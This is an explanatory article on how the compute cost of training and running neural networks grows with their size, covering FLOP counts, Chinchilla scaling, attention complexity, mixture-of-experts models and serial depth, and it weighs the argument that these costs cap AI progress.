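# Does compute cost grow faster than neural network size, and does that limit AI scaling?

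## What grows, what it costs, and what "superlinear" means

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour comes from repeated small adjustments on a very large number of examples, not from rules that someone wrote out. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and for years developers have improved them in large part by building them bigger and training them on more text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. People disagree about whether a network's cost grows faster than its size, and whether such growth would stop AI systems from becoming much more capable, often because they mean different things by "size" and "cost".

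### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is made of *units*. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes on a result. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer before. The network's *parameters* are its weights and a few other adjustable numbers.

Suppose a network has two inputs, one layer of two units (A and B) and a single output unit. Four weights connect the inputs to A and B, and two more connect A and B to the output, for a total of six parameters. The inputs are 1 and 2. Unit A has weights 0.5 and 1, so its sum is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. Unit B has weights 1 and −1, so its sum is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −1. Under a common rule, a unit outputs 0 if its sum is negative, so B outputs 0. The output unit has weights 2 and 3, so its result is 2 × 2.5 + 3 × 0 = 5. This calculation from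 input to output is called a *forward pass*.

Training changes the weights. If the right answer was 4, the output is too high by 1, and a *backward pass* computes how strongly the output depends on each weight. For example, raising the output unit's weight on A by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.025. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that shrinks the error. If each step is one hundredth of how strongly the output depends on that weight, A's weights fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.48 and 0.96, the output unit's weight on A falls from 2 to 1.975, and the same inputs now give 4.74. The weights into and out of B don't change, because B's output was 0 for these inputs.

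In a language model, the numbers represent text, which is split into *tokens*, pieces about as long as a short word. Most of the model's training consists of predicting the next token, trillions of times, in text where the answer is already known.

The usual measure of all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. The forward pass above took six multiplications and three additions. In a wide layer the additions nearly catch up with the multiplications, so the convention is two FLOP per weight. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, since each layer needs two calculations of the forward pass's size: one for how the error depends on the layer's weights, another for how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before then uses. Two plus four makes six, and hence the rule of thumb that the online textbook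 How To Scale Your Model, in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, derives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out some of the computation, but its estimate is close. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report for a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, gives a figure of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 6.3 × 10²⁴ from the rule. Training a frontier model now takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that this would take about 400 million years if everyone on Earth did one operation per second.

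### Four measures of size

A network's size can mean its number of units, its total parameters, its *active parameters* (those used to process one token) or its depth, the number of layers a token passes through one after another. In the tiny network, every parameter is active. In many current networks, most parameters are inactive for each token because developers use a *mixture of experts*, a design that splits layers into many parts and sends each token through only a few.

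The Chinese company DeepSeek released two such networks in 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows how much the measures differ. Developers rarely publish a count of units. The closest figure they commonly publish is width, the number of values per token that one layer passes to the next.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Pro relative to Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | 5.6 times |
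| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion | 3.8 times |
| Width | 4,096 | 7,168 | 1.75 times |
| Depth (layers) | 43 | 61 | 1.4 times |

Total parameters can also grow while active parameters stay constant. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tests a family of small networks that all have eight layers and about 82 million active parameters, but range from 82 million to 765 million parameters in total. It also tests two larger networks with 15 layers and about a billion active parameters each, one with 1 billion parameters in total and the other with 8.5 billion. The amount of arithmetic per token is nearly the same within each group. However, the inactive parameters still have to stay in memory, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out.

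Even a parameter count depends on a convention. The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back hold many parameters, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) includes them in the sizes it reports but leaves them out of its scaling analysis. It also treats operations per token and active parameters as separate quantities, which is safer.

### Four measures of cost

Cost can mean operations, elapsed time, energy or money. The number of operations is roughly fixed for a given network and amount of training text, while time, energy and money also depend on the machines.

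Training time equals the same training compute divided by the hardware's actual rate of work, according to a formula from EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. *Apertus* estimates that the 70-billion-parameter run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic. Twice as many chips, each working at the same rate, would perform the same total number of operations in about 45 days. The run would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of energy, assuming each chip module draws 560 watts.

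The dollar cost of a training run depends on the price of GPU time, which changes. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put elapsed time first in *Olmo 3* because they consider it more representative of the resources used than a single dollar figure. Their 32-billion-parameter language model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs. That comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or $4.1 million at $3.

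Energy and cost estimates also depend on what they include. The Apertus estimate covers only the chips. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), a study of the Olmo 3 project, multiplies the chips' consumption by about 2.1 to include the rest of the data centre. It also found that the final training runs used only 18% of the project's GPU-hours. Experiments, failed runs and tests of alternatives used the other 82%, so counting only the final runs understates the GPU-hours used in development about fivefold. Outsiders mostly have to estimate the figures for commercial models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours and $490 million, based largely on vague public statements by the company.

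### Exponents, constant factors and limits

Once it is clear which size and which cost are under comparison, a simple formula often describes how one grows with the other:

cost = a × size^k

The exponent k determines the kind of growth. At k = 1 growth is linear, and doubling the size doubles the cost. Above 1 it is *superlinear*, and doubling the size more than doubles the cost. Below 1 it is sublinear. Small differences in k matter a great deal over a long climb, as a network that costs $1,000 at the start shows:

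| Exponent | Cost at twice the size | Cost at 10 times the size | Cost at 1,000 times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| k = 1.5 | $2,800 | $32,000 | $32 million |
| k = 2 | $4,000 | $100,000 | $1 billion |

None of these is exponential growth, though people often use the word loosely. Our World in Data, for example, writes that growing models "require exponentially more computational resources". In exponential growth, every equal *addition* to the size multiplies the cost by the same factor. If the cost doubled with each further billion parameters, going from one billion to a thousand billion would multiply it by a number with 301 digits, and no one has seen anything like that in neural networks.

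You can estimate k from two networks by dividing the logarithm of the cost ratio by the logarithm of the size ratio. Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, a ratio of 4.6. According to measurements by Morrison and colleagues, base training for the larger version took 4.5 times the GPU-hours and 4.8 times the energy (1,515 megawatt-hours against 315). Both ratios give a k of about 1.0. Two networks are weak evidence, and the result holds only because they trained on similar amounts of text.

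A chip that does the same work for half the energy halves the constant factor a for networks of every size but leaves the exponent k unchanged. How much larger a network the saving allows depends on k. If a falls to a tenth, the same money pays for a network ten times larger at k = 1 but only 3.2 times larger at k = 2. A design with a higher exponent can also be cheaper over a wide range of sizes. For example, a design that costs size² is cheaper than one that costs 1,000 × size until the size reaches 1,000.

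A *hard limit* is a size or capability that cannot be exceeded at any affordable price. An exponent alone does not produce one, because for any k the formula gives a finite cost at every size. An example of a formula with a hard limit is cost = a / (1 − size/M). The cost is 2a at half of M and 100a at 99% of M, and no budget is enough to reach M.

Under the ordinary formula, a fixed budget limits network size, but the limit rises whenever the budget does. With a budget B, the largest affordable network has size (B/a)^(1/k). If B grows fivefold a year, that size grows fivefold a year at k = 1 and about 2.2-fold a year at k = 2.

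Physical supplies can work the same way. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. The electricity available to a network of US data centres would allow 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the supply of chips would allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. These limits are specific to 2030. According to the same analysis, a developer willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could exceed the electricity limit.

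### One layer, two exponents

A layer that connects each of n units to each of n others has n² weights, because each receiving unit needs n weights. A forward pass through the layer takes 2n² FLOP per token. Doubling n from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of weights from one million to four million and the FLOP per token from two million to eight million.

Whether compute grows faster than network size depends on how you measure size. Doubling the units quadrupled the operations, so k is 2 when size is the number of units. But parameters grow as the square of the units, so they quadrupled too. Compute therefore stayed at two FLOP per weight, which makes k equal to 1 when size is the number of parameters.

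Compute grows with the square of the number of units when layers get wider and every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. When developers instead add layers of the same width, compute grows linearly with both units and parameters, though each token then goes through more steps in sequence, which affects how long it takes. If each unit connected to a fixed number of others, say 100, a layer of n units would have 100n weights, and doubling the units would only double the compute. In a mixture-of-experts network, developers can add experts, which increases units and total parameters but barely changes the operations per token, so k is close to zero over that range.

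### The argument in four premises

Some people conclude from costs like these that AI is heading for a ceiling, among them recently the computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Stated in general form, the argument has four premises:

1. The cost of a neural network grows faster than its size.
2. More capability needs more size.
3. Chips, power and money cannot grow to match.
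4. No redesign of the networks or of the machines escapes this.

The conclusion is that very capable systems, able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, are out of reach.

The word "size" must mean the same thing in the first two premises. The cost of the layer of n units is superlinear only when size is measured in units, whereas research on capability usually counts parameters, so an argument that took its cost from one measure and its capability from the other would be invalid. Another version of the argument doesn't need the first premise. If each modest gain in capability required an enormous increase in size, the cost could exceed any budget even at k = 1.

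"Out of reach" can also mean either out of reach for now or beyond a hard limit. The third premise is about what people can supply and pay for, which may change from one decade to the next. To establish a hard limit, the shortage would have to be permanent, and the fourth premise would have to cover designs that nobody has tried yet.

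## How the number of operations grows with network size

Whether compute cost grows faster than network size is easiest to check by counting operations, because a network's design almost completely determines their number. The answer for a single token differs from the answer for a whole training run.

### The work for one token

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. This takes two FLOP per weight, so a forward pass through a network with N active parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

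*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses the dimensions of the tables being multiplied to derive why the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Suppose 500 tokens go through a layer that turns 1,000 values into 4,000. The forward pass multiplies a 4,000 × 1,000 table of weights by a 1,000 × 500 table of inputs, which takes 4,000 × 1,000 × 500 = 2 billion steps of one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass does one calculation for the weights, multiplying a 4,000 × 500 table by a 500 × 1,000 table, and one for the inputs, multiplying a 1,000 × 4,000 table by a 4,000 × 500 table. Both involve the same three numbers, so each takes another 2 billion steps. The total is 6 billion steps, or 12 billion FLOP, which is 6 FLOP per weight per token.

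These rules ignore small operations such as setting negative sums to zero. The number of these operations grows with a layer's width, while the number of weights grows with the width squared. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat these operations as negligible at widths around 10,000, which are typical of large language models.

### Wider networks and deeper networks

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of network that dates from 2017. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. In the standard design with width d, the attention part has four tables of d × d weights. The feed-forward part expands the d values to 4d and shrinks them back to d, which takes two tables of 4d² weights each. That adds up to 12d² per layer, and hence the approximation in *Scaling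 Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020):

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

You can check the formula against two DeepMind networks, Gopher and Chinchilla, whose dimensions appear in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). Both have 80 layers. Gopher has a width of 16,384 and Chinchilla 8,192, so the formula gives 258 billion and 64 billion parameters. The actual sizes are 280 billion and 70 billion, both about 9% higher. Gopher is twice as wide and has four times the parameters, so each token takes four times as many operations.

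The number of units is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the width d, because every list inside a layer has d values or a small multiple of d. The next table shows three ways to quadruple the number of units in a 50-layer network.

| | Layers | Width | Parameters | Forward FLOP per token | Exponent k in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 5,000 | 15 billion | 30 billion | |
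| Wider only | 50 | 20,000 | 240 billion | 480 billion | 2 |
| Deeper only | 200 | 5,000 | 60 billion | 120 billion | 1 |
| Both | 100 | 10,000 | 120 billion | 240 billion | 1.5 |

In the last row, layers and width both double, so the number of units grows fourfold and the number of operations eightfold. Since 8 is 4 to the power 1.5, k is 1.5. Developers usually scale networks in roughly this way. From DeepSeek's V4-Flash to its V4-Pro, width times depth grows about 2.5-fold and active parameters grow 3.8-fold, so k is about 1.5. If network size is measured in parameters instead of units, k is 1 in every row.

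The computation per token grows faster than the number of units in most networks that people build, but the number of units is a poor guide to how well a network works. Kaplan and colleagues compared a network of 6 layers and width 4,288 with one of 48 layers and width 1,600. The second has three times as many units (layers × width) but only about 11% more parameters. The two networks' losses (the prediction error that training reduces) were within 3% of each other. Across a wide range of shapes, the loss depended strongly on the number of parameters and only weakly on how they were arranged into layers. The fact that computation grows with the square of the number of units is therefore weak evidence that better networks need disproportionately more computation per token.

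### Attention and the length of the text

Attention adds a cost that does not depend on the number of parameters. For each token, a layer computes three lists of numbers, called a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values according to those shares.

With lists of length d, each comparison takes about 2d FLOP and adding in the value takes another 2d. In a text of n tokens, each token has an average of n/2 tokens before it, so attention requires about 2nd FLOP per token per layer. Doubling the length of the text doubles the attention compute per token and quadruples it for the whole text. People often criticize transformers for this quadratic compute cost, which grows with the square of the text's length.

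The operations per token for attention grow with layers × width, while those for the weights grow with layers × width². In each layer, attention takes 2dn FLOP per token and the weights take 24d², where n is the number of tokens and d is the width, so the ratio of attention to weights is n/(12d). For a network 10,000 wide, attention adds less than 1% at 1,000 tokens and 8% at 10,000. It takes as many operations as the weights at 120,000 tokens and about eight times as many at a million. Doubling the width halves all these ratios. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave attention scores out of their model of training because texts are usually short compared with the width of the feed-forward part for most of a training run. Leaving them out would seriously underestimate the compute for a chatbot that has to read a million tokens of documents.

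Known results rule out a much faster way to compute attention only if the *strong exponential time hypothesis* (SETH) is true. SETH is a conjecture about logical formulas with n yes-or-no variables, and most specialists find it plausible. Trying every combination of values to see whether any makes the formula true takes 2ⁿ attempts. SETH states that no algorithm does substantially better across all such formulas, for example by always finishing in 2^(0.99n) steps. Nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP.

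*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) linked the number of steps attention needs to the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) through a problem about pairs. Given two sets, each containing n lists of zeros and ones, the problem is to determine whether some list from the first set has no 1 in the same position as some list from the second. If SETH holds, no method is much faster than checking all n² pairs. The paper showed, by way of a related pair problem, how to write one set as queries and the other as keys so that the attention output reveals the answer. An algorithm that computed attention in, say, n^1.9 steps would therefore solve the original problem in about n^1.9 steps too, which SETH rules out.

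Most earlier lower bounds on approximating attention ruled out only fast algorithms that are extremely accurate, and the exceptions had other restrictions, such as unrealistically large numbers in the queries and keys. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) closed most of this gap. Suppose all the values lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm that always answers one half is never wrong by more than one half. Assuming SETH, no algorithm whose time grows as n to a power below 2 can guarantee a smaller error on every input. The proof adds dummy keys and stretches the scores so that one closely matching pair outweighs all the dummies, while the poor matches together count for almost nothing. The output is then near one of two extremes, depending on whether a close match exists, so even a crude approximation is enough to tell whether there is one.

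The guarantee has to cover every input, including ones built to be difficult. Haverbeck and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out methods that work well on typical text or that exploit some regularity in it. The result also stops holding abruptly once the queries and keys are short enough lists of small enough numbers, because known algorithms can then compute attention almost exactly in nearly linear time.

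Developers can use several kinds of shortcut. Sparse methods use only a small set of earlier tokens. If a method kept 2,000 tokens out of a million, the averaging step for the last token in the text would take 1/500 of the work, but the method would still have to find the right 2,000. Haverbeck and colleagues show that this search is hard to speed up for all inputs, even if a program can spend a long time organising the keys beforehand. Low-rank methods replace the full grid of comparisons with a smaller approximation. Duman Keles and colleagues describe another approximation that takes linear time, though the number of operations rises exponentially with the order of the formula it uses, and therefore with its accuracy.

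Other designs drop attention altogether. Mamba carries a running summary of the text from token to token, so the number of operations grows almost linearly with the text's length. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) prove that, if SETH holds, no model that runs in subquadratic time can find the most similar pair among a large enough number of documents, whereas a single attention unit with simple layers around it can handle a version of the task. The theorem limits total running time, so a model like Mamba could still solve the problem by taking many more steps, but it would then lose its speed advantage. The theorem applies to very large inputs and does not establish the length at which a particular model starts to fail.

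These bounds show that when a system has to compare every part of its input with every other part, the number of operations this takes depends on the length of the input. They do not limit the size of the network.

### Many parameters, few of them active

Mixture of experts weakens the link between operations and total parameters. In Small 4, a 2026 model from the French company Mistral AI, each token goes through only 4 of 128 experts. A small extra table of weights, the *router*, scores the experts for each token, and only the chosen ones run. The next token may use four others. The model has 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. About 5% of the parameters are active, compared with about 3% of the experts, because every token also uses the attention weights and other shared parts. Based on these rounded figures, the experts hold roughly 117 billion parameters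 and the shared parts hold 2 or 3 billion.

A larger example is Mistral Large 4, released in a test version on 6 October 2026. According to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), the technical documentation gives 1.05 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. By the 2N rule, each token takes about 98 billion FLOP. A *dense* network of the same total size, which uses every parameter for every token, would take 2.1 trillion, or 21 times as many. Both figures leave out the attention scores, which matter for a model that accepts up to a million tokens. Routing doesn't reduce the operations needed for those scores, so they exceed the operations for the weights at a shorter text length than in a dense network.

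Large 4 replaces a model that Mistral (2025) lists at 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters. Large 4 has 56% more total parameters and uses about 20% more operations per token, so k is about 0.4 when size means total parameters. k is above zero because the number of active parameters also grew.

The extra parameters help only if they make the model better. The early evidence was mixed. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Clark and colleagues in which the benefit of adding experts shrank as networks grew, but note that it kept the number of training tokens fixed, which may have understated the benefit. Later results are more favourable. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a group at the Chinese company Tencent found that the best share of active parameters gets smaller as total size grows. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026)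 fits a formula to training runs at five compute budgets. At every budget, greater sparsity raised the best total size, lowered the best number of active parameters and reduced the loss.

It is less clear how much this changes the growth in compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in scaling laws rather than the exponents. A better constant means that reaching a given quality takes less compute, but each further improvement still requires about the same multiple of compute as before.

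### From one token to a training run

The compute for a whole training run is 6 × N × the number of tokens, so how fast it grows with network size depends on how much text a larger network needs. If networks of every size train on the same amount of text, compute grows in proportion to N and k is 1. If the amount of text grows in proportion to N, compute grows as N² and k is 2.

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best use of a fixed compute budget and recommended the second course. Their result, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained to test it, comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting 20N in place of the number of tokens gives:

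training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

| Parameters (dense) | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Each tenfold increase in size requires a hundred times as much compute. The more exact estimates by Hoffmann and colleagues are close to the formula's results, at 1.23 × 10²² FLOP for 10 billion parameters and 1.27 × 10²⁶ for 1 trillion. For 10 trillion parameters, they estimate 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion training tokens. The formula also gives the best dense network for a given compute budget, which for 10²⁶ FLOP has about 900 billion parameters and is trained on about 18 trillion tokens.

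This exponent of 2 is in parameters, not units, so the first premise holds for training compute when developers follow the Chinchilla rule.

### Why the text should grow with the network

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss of a network with N parameters, trained on D tokens, by this formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra error from the limited amount of training text. Researchers fit A, B, α and β to the results of training runs.

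With a fixed compute budget, making the network 1% larger means training it on about 1% less text. The second term then falls by α percent and the third rises by β percent. The best split is where these two changes cancel out. If α and β are equal, that happens when the two terms are equal, and they stay equal only if parameters and tokens grow at the same rate. The ratio of tokens to parameters depends on A and B. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), with α at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A.

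A developer can use those values to estimate the effect of using all extra compute to enlarge the network. The sum of the second and third terms is the avoidable loss. For a network of 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, ten times the compute cuts this loss by 28% if only the network grows, and by 33% if the network and text grow together. With a hundred times the compute, the cuts are 40% and 55%, respectively. Without more text, the cut can't exceed 50%, however large the network, because the third term stays the same.

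A developer can depart from the rule by a factor of four in either direction without ruining the model, though. At the original budget, a network with 400 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens would have about 12% more avoidable loss than the best choice, and so would a network with 25 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens.

### How firm is the exponent of 2?

When α and β differ, the best amount of training text grows as N^(α/β), so training compute grows as N^k, where k = 1 + α/β. The value k = 2 is an empirical finding about language models and their training text, and estimates of k have varied.

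Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 networks with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and estimated the best allocation in three ways. First, they trained networks of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which did best at each level of compute. Second, they set nine compute budgets and varied network size within each. Third, they fitted the loss formula to all the results. Kaplan and colleagues had studied the same problem two years earlier and reached a very different answer.

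| Estimate | Best size grows as | Exponent k of training compute | Compute for a network 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, fixed sizes | compute^0.50 | 2.0 | 10,000 times |
| Hoffmann, fixed budgets | compute^0.49 | 2.04 | 12,000 times |
| Hoffmann, fitted formula | compute^0.46 | 2.17 | 22,000 times |
| Kaplan | compute^0.73 | 1.37 | 550 times |

Kaplan's figures imply that most of any extra compute should go into a larger network, with only slightly more text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the *learning rate*, the size of the adjustments during training, which normally shrinks as a run goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule and number of tokens for all their networks, and treated the loss partway through a run as the loss from a shorter run. But in a run planned to be short, the learning rate would have shrunk sooner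 and the final loss would have been lower. This made short training look worse than it is and distorted the estimate of how the best network size and amount of text grow with compute. Many of Kaplan's networks were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

For a while, developers followed the earlier advice. Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Because the amount of text stayed about the same, the number of tokens per parameter fell from 1.7 to 0.5 as the networks grew, and training compute grew no faster than size. To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla using about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored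 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and it also did better on nearly all the other tasks they tried.

That is only one direct test, and the paper acknowledges that it had only two comparable runs at that scale. The paper also reports signs that the best size grows more slowly at large budgets than its formula predicts, which would push k somewhat above 2.

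*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original analysis, reports that other groups have mostly confirmed the near-equal growth of parameters and tokens. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) also treats the two growth rates as equal within statistical error. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less universal. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it nearly optimal on the Pile, a public collection of text, but *Chinchilla Scaling* also reports a study in which better text lowered the best ratio. A different ratio changes the 120 in the formula, but k is still 2 as long as the ratio is the same for small and large networks.

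### Small networks with far more text

The Chinchilla rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't count the compute used to run the model afterwards. A popular model may process trillions of tokens for its users, and each token requires 2N FLOP, so a company has good reason to train a smaller network for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained for this reason, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* gives the same explanation for many open models.

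The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. This took about eleven times the compute that the Chinchilla rule would assign to a network of that size. The same compute could have trained a network of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. With the constants used above, the larger network would have had about 8% less avoidable loss, but it would have needed 3.3 times as many operations to process each token. After about 20 trillion tokens of use, the smaller network will have saved as many operations as its entire training run took.

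Developers who overtrain their models can choose how fast compute grows with size. If a developer trains all its models on the same large collection of text, compute grows linearly with size, as it roughly did between the two versions of Olmo 3, and larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. With 15 trillion tokens, a developer could train dense networks of up to 750 billion parameters before dropping below 20 tokens per parameter. Beyond that size, following the Chinchilla rule requires more text, so compute grows with the square of size again.

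For sparse networks, the 6N rule applies to active parameters. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) counts the operations per training token as 6 times the number of active parameters, plus the operations used for attention. A dense network the size of Mistral Large 4, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would need 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A network with 49 billion active parameters would need 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same text, excluding attention.

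There is no equally simple rule for how much text such a network should get. The results in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* imply that it should get more text as it becomes sparser, because a fixed amount of compute can process more tokens when fewer parameters are active. If developers kept the share of active parameters constant and increased the text in proportion to total size, compute would still grow with the square of total size. The Tencent results suggest that the best share falls as networks grow. In that case, with the same increase in text, compute would grow more slowly than the square of total size.

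## How long one pass takes: depth, unit speed and serial steps

How long a forward pass takes depends on how many operations must run one after another, not only on the total number. With enough hardware, a machine can do a trillion operations at once if none needs another's result, but ten operations that each need the previous result take ten steps on any machine. In a neural network, the number of these sequential steps grows much more slowly than the number of parameters.

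### Work that can be shared out and work that has to wait

In the six-parameter network, units A and B depend only on the inputs, so two processors could compute them at the same time. The output unit depends on both results, so it has to be computed afterward. Similarly, ten thousand units in one layer could all be computed at once, but the next layer would have to come after them. Even the sum inside a unit can mostly be done in parallel, because a machine can add the products in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Adding 1,000 products this way takes 10 rounds, and adding a million takes only 20. With enough hardware, widening a layer therefore adds very little time to a pass, but adding a layer always makes the pass longer because its units can't be computed until the previous layer is finished.

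Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much parallel hardware can help. Suppose a share s of a job is *serial*, meaning that its steps have to follow one another, and n processors can split the rest evenly. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a job takes 100 seconds on one processor and 5 of those seconds are serial work, ten processors finish it in 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 seconds, which is 6.9 times as fast. A hundred processors finish it in 5.95 seconds, or 16.8 times as fast. The serial work still takes 5 seconds however many processors are added, so the job can never run more than 20 times as fast.

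A wider network doesn't have to take longer if it runs on more processors, because the serial share of the work depends on the job. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the arithmetic but leaves the number of layers the same. If the parallel part of the example grew fourfold, from 95 seconds to 380, and the serial part stayed at 5, then 400 processors would finish the larger job in the same 5.95 seconds.

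### How depth grows with size

Since layers are what a pass has to wait for, it matters how many of them developers add as networks grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on the best balance between depth and width, so they fitted a curve to the networks that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained:

layers ≈ 3.67 × (parameters / 1 million)^0.27

The formula gives 24 layers for a billion parameters, 82 for a hundred billion and 153 for a trillion, or about 1.9 times the layers for every tenfold increase in parameters. It describes what one group of developers chose to build, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that it may be only a rule of thumb.

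The predicted depth is still close for DeepSeek's two networks from 2026, as long as size means active parameters. For V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, the prediction is 47 layers, and the network has 43. For V4-Pro, with 49 billion, the prediction is 68, and the network has 61. Using V4-Pro's total of 1.6 trillion parameters instead would give 174 layers, nearly three times the actual number. Experts sit side by side within a layer, so adding more of them raises the total parameter count without adding layers.

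If every layer took the same time, the time for one pass would grow as the number of parameters to the power of 0.27, while the number of operations would grow in proportion to the number of parameters. If size is measured by the number of units (layers × width) instead, the exponents are about 0.4 for time and 1.6 for operations.

Developers also have some freedom to make networks shallower. Kaplan and colleagues compared networks of 6 and 48 layers and found nearly the same loss, although a pass through the deeper one has to go through eight times as many layers in sequence. Those networks were small by current standards, and nobody has shown that frontier models could lose most of their layers with so little effect on loss. Developers can also reduce the number of serial steps within each layer. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) says that a standard transformer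 layer has four matrix multiplications (a table of weights times a list of numbers) that have to happen one after another. Google's PaLM models ran the attention and feed-forward parts at the same time, which can reduce the four to two.

### Neurons and clock cycles

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the peak speed of biological neurons at about 200 firings per second and the speed of a modern microprocessor at about 2 billion clock cycles per second. He used this ten-million-fold gap to argue that machines could eventually think far faster than people. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives typical rates of 1 to 100 firings per second for the brain and about a billion cycles per second for a GPU, and a reply to it assumes 1,000 steps per second for the brain. Average firing rates are much lower, and *Thoughts on hardware / compute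 requirements for AGI* (2023) starts from an estimate of perhaps 0.1 to 1 per second.

*Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, points out that a neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet people carry out complex behaviours in a few hundred milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds per step, half a second has room for only 100 steps in a row. The brain must therefore use a short chain of steps in which enormous numbers of neurons work at once. The paper contrasts this with the AI programs of its day, which needed millions of steps.

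Current language models are much closer to the brain in this respect. V4-Pro has 61 layers, so one pass takes roughly 240 matrix multiplications in sequence if each layer has the standard four. But the 100-step argument covers only what a brain does at a glance. Someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for about 700,000 steps of 5 milliseconds.

Bostrom's factor of ten million compares a neuron's firing with a clock cycle, but a chip needs many cycles to compute a layer. On an Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, a read from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 cycles and one from the next level takes 200 to 350, according to the essay on clock speeds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication, however small the matrices, which is about 6,300 cycles at the chip's clock rate of 1.41 billion cycles per second. A layer with four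 multiplications therefore takes at least 18 microseconds, or 25,000 cycles. That is still about 280 times faster than one 5-millisecond step in the brain, but far less than Bostrom's factor of ten million.

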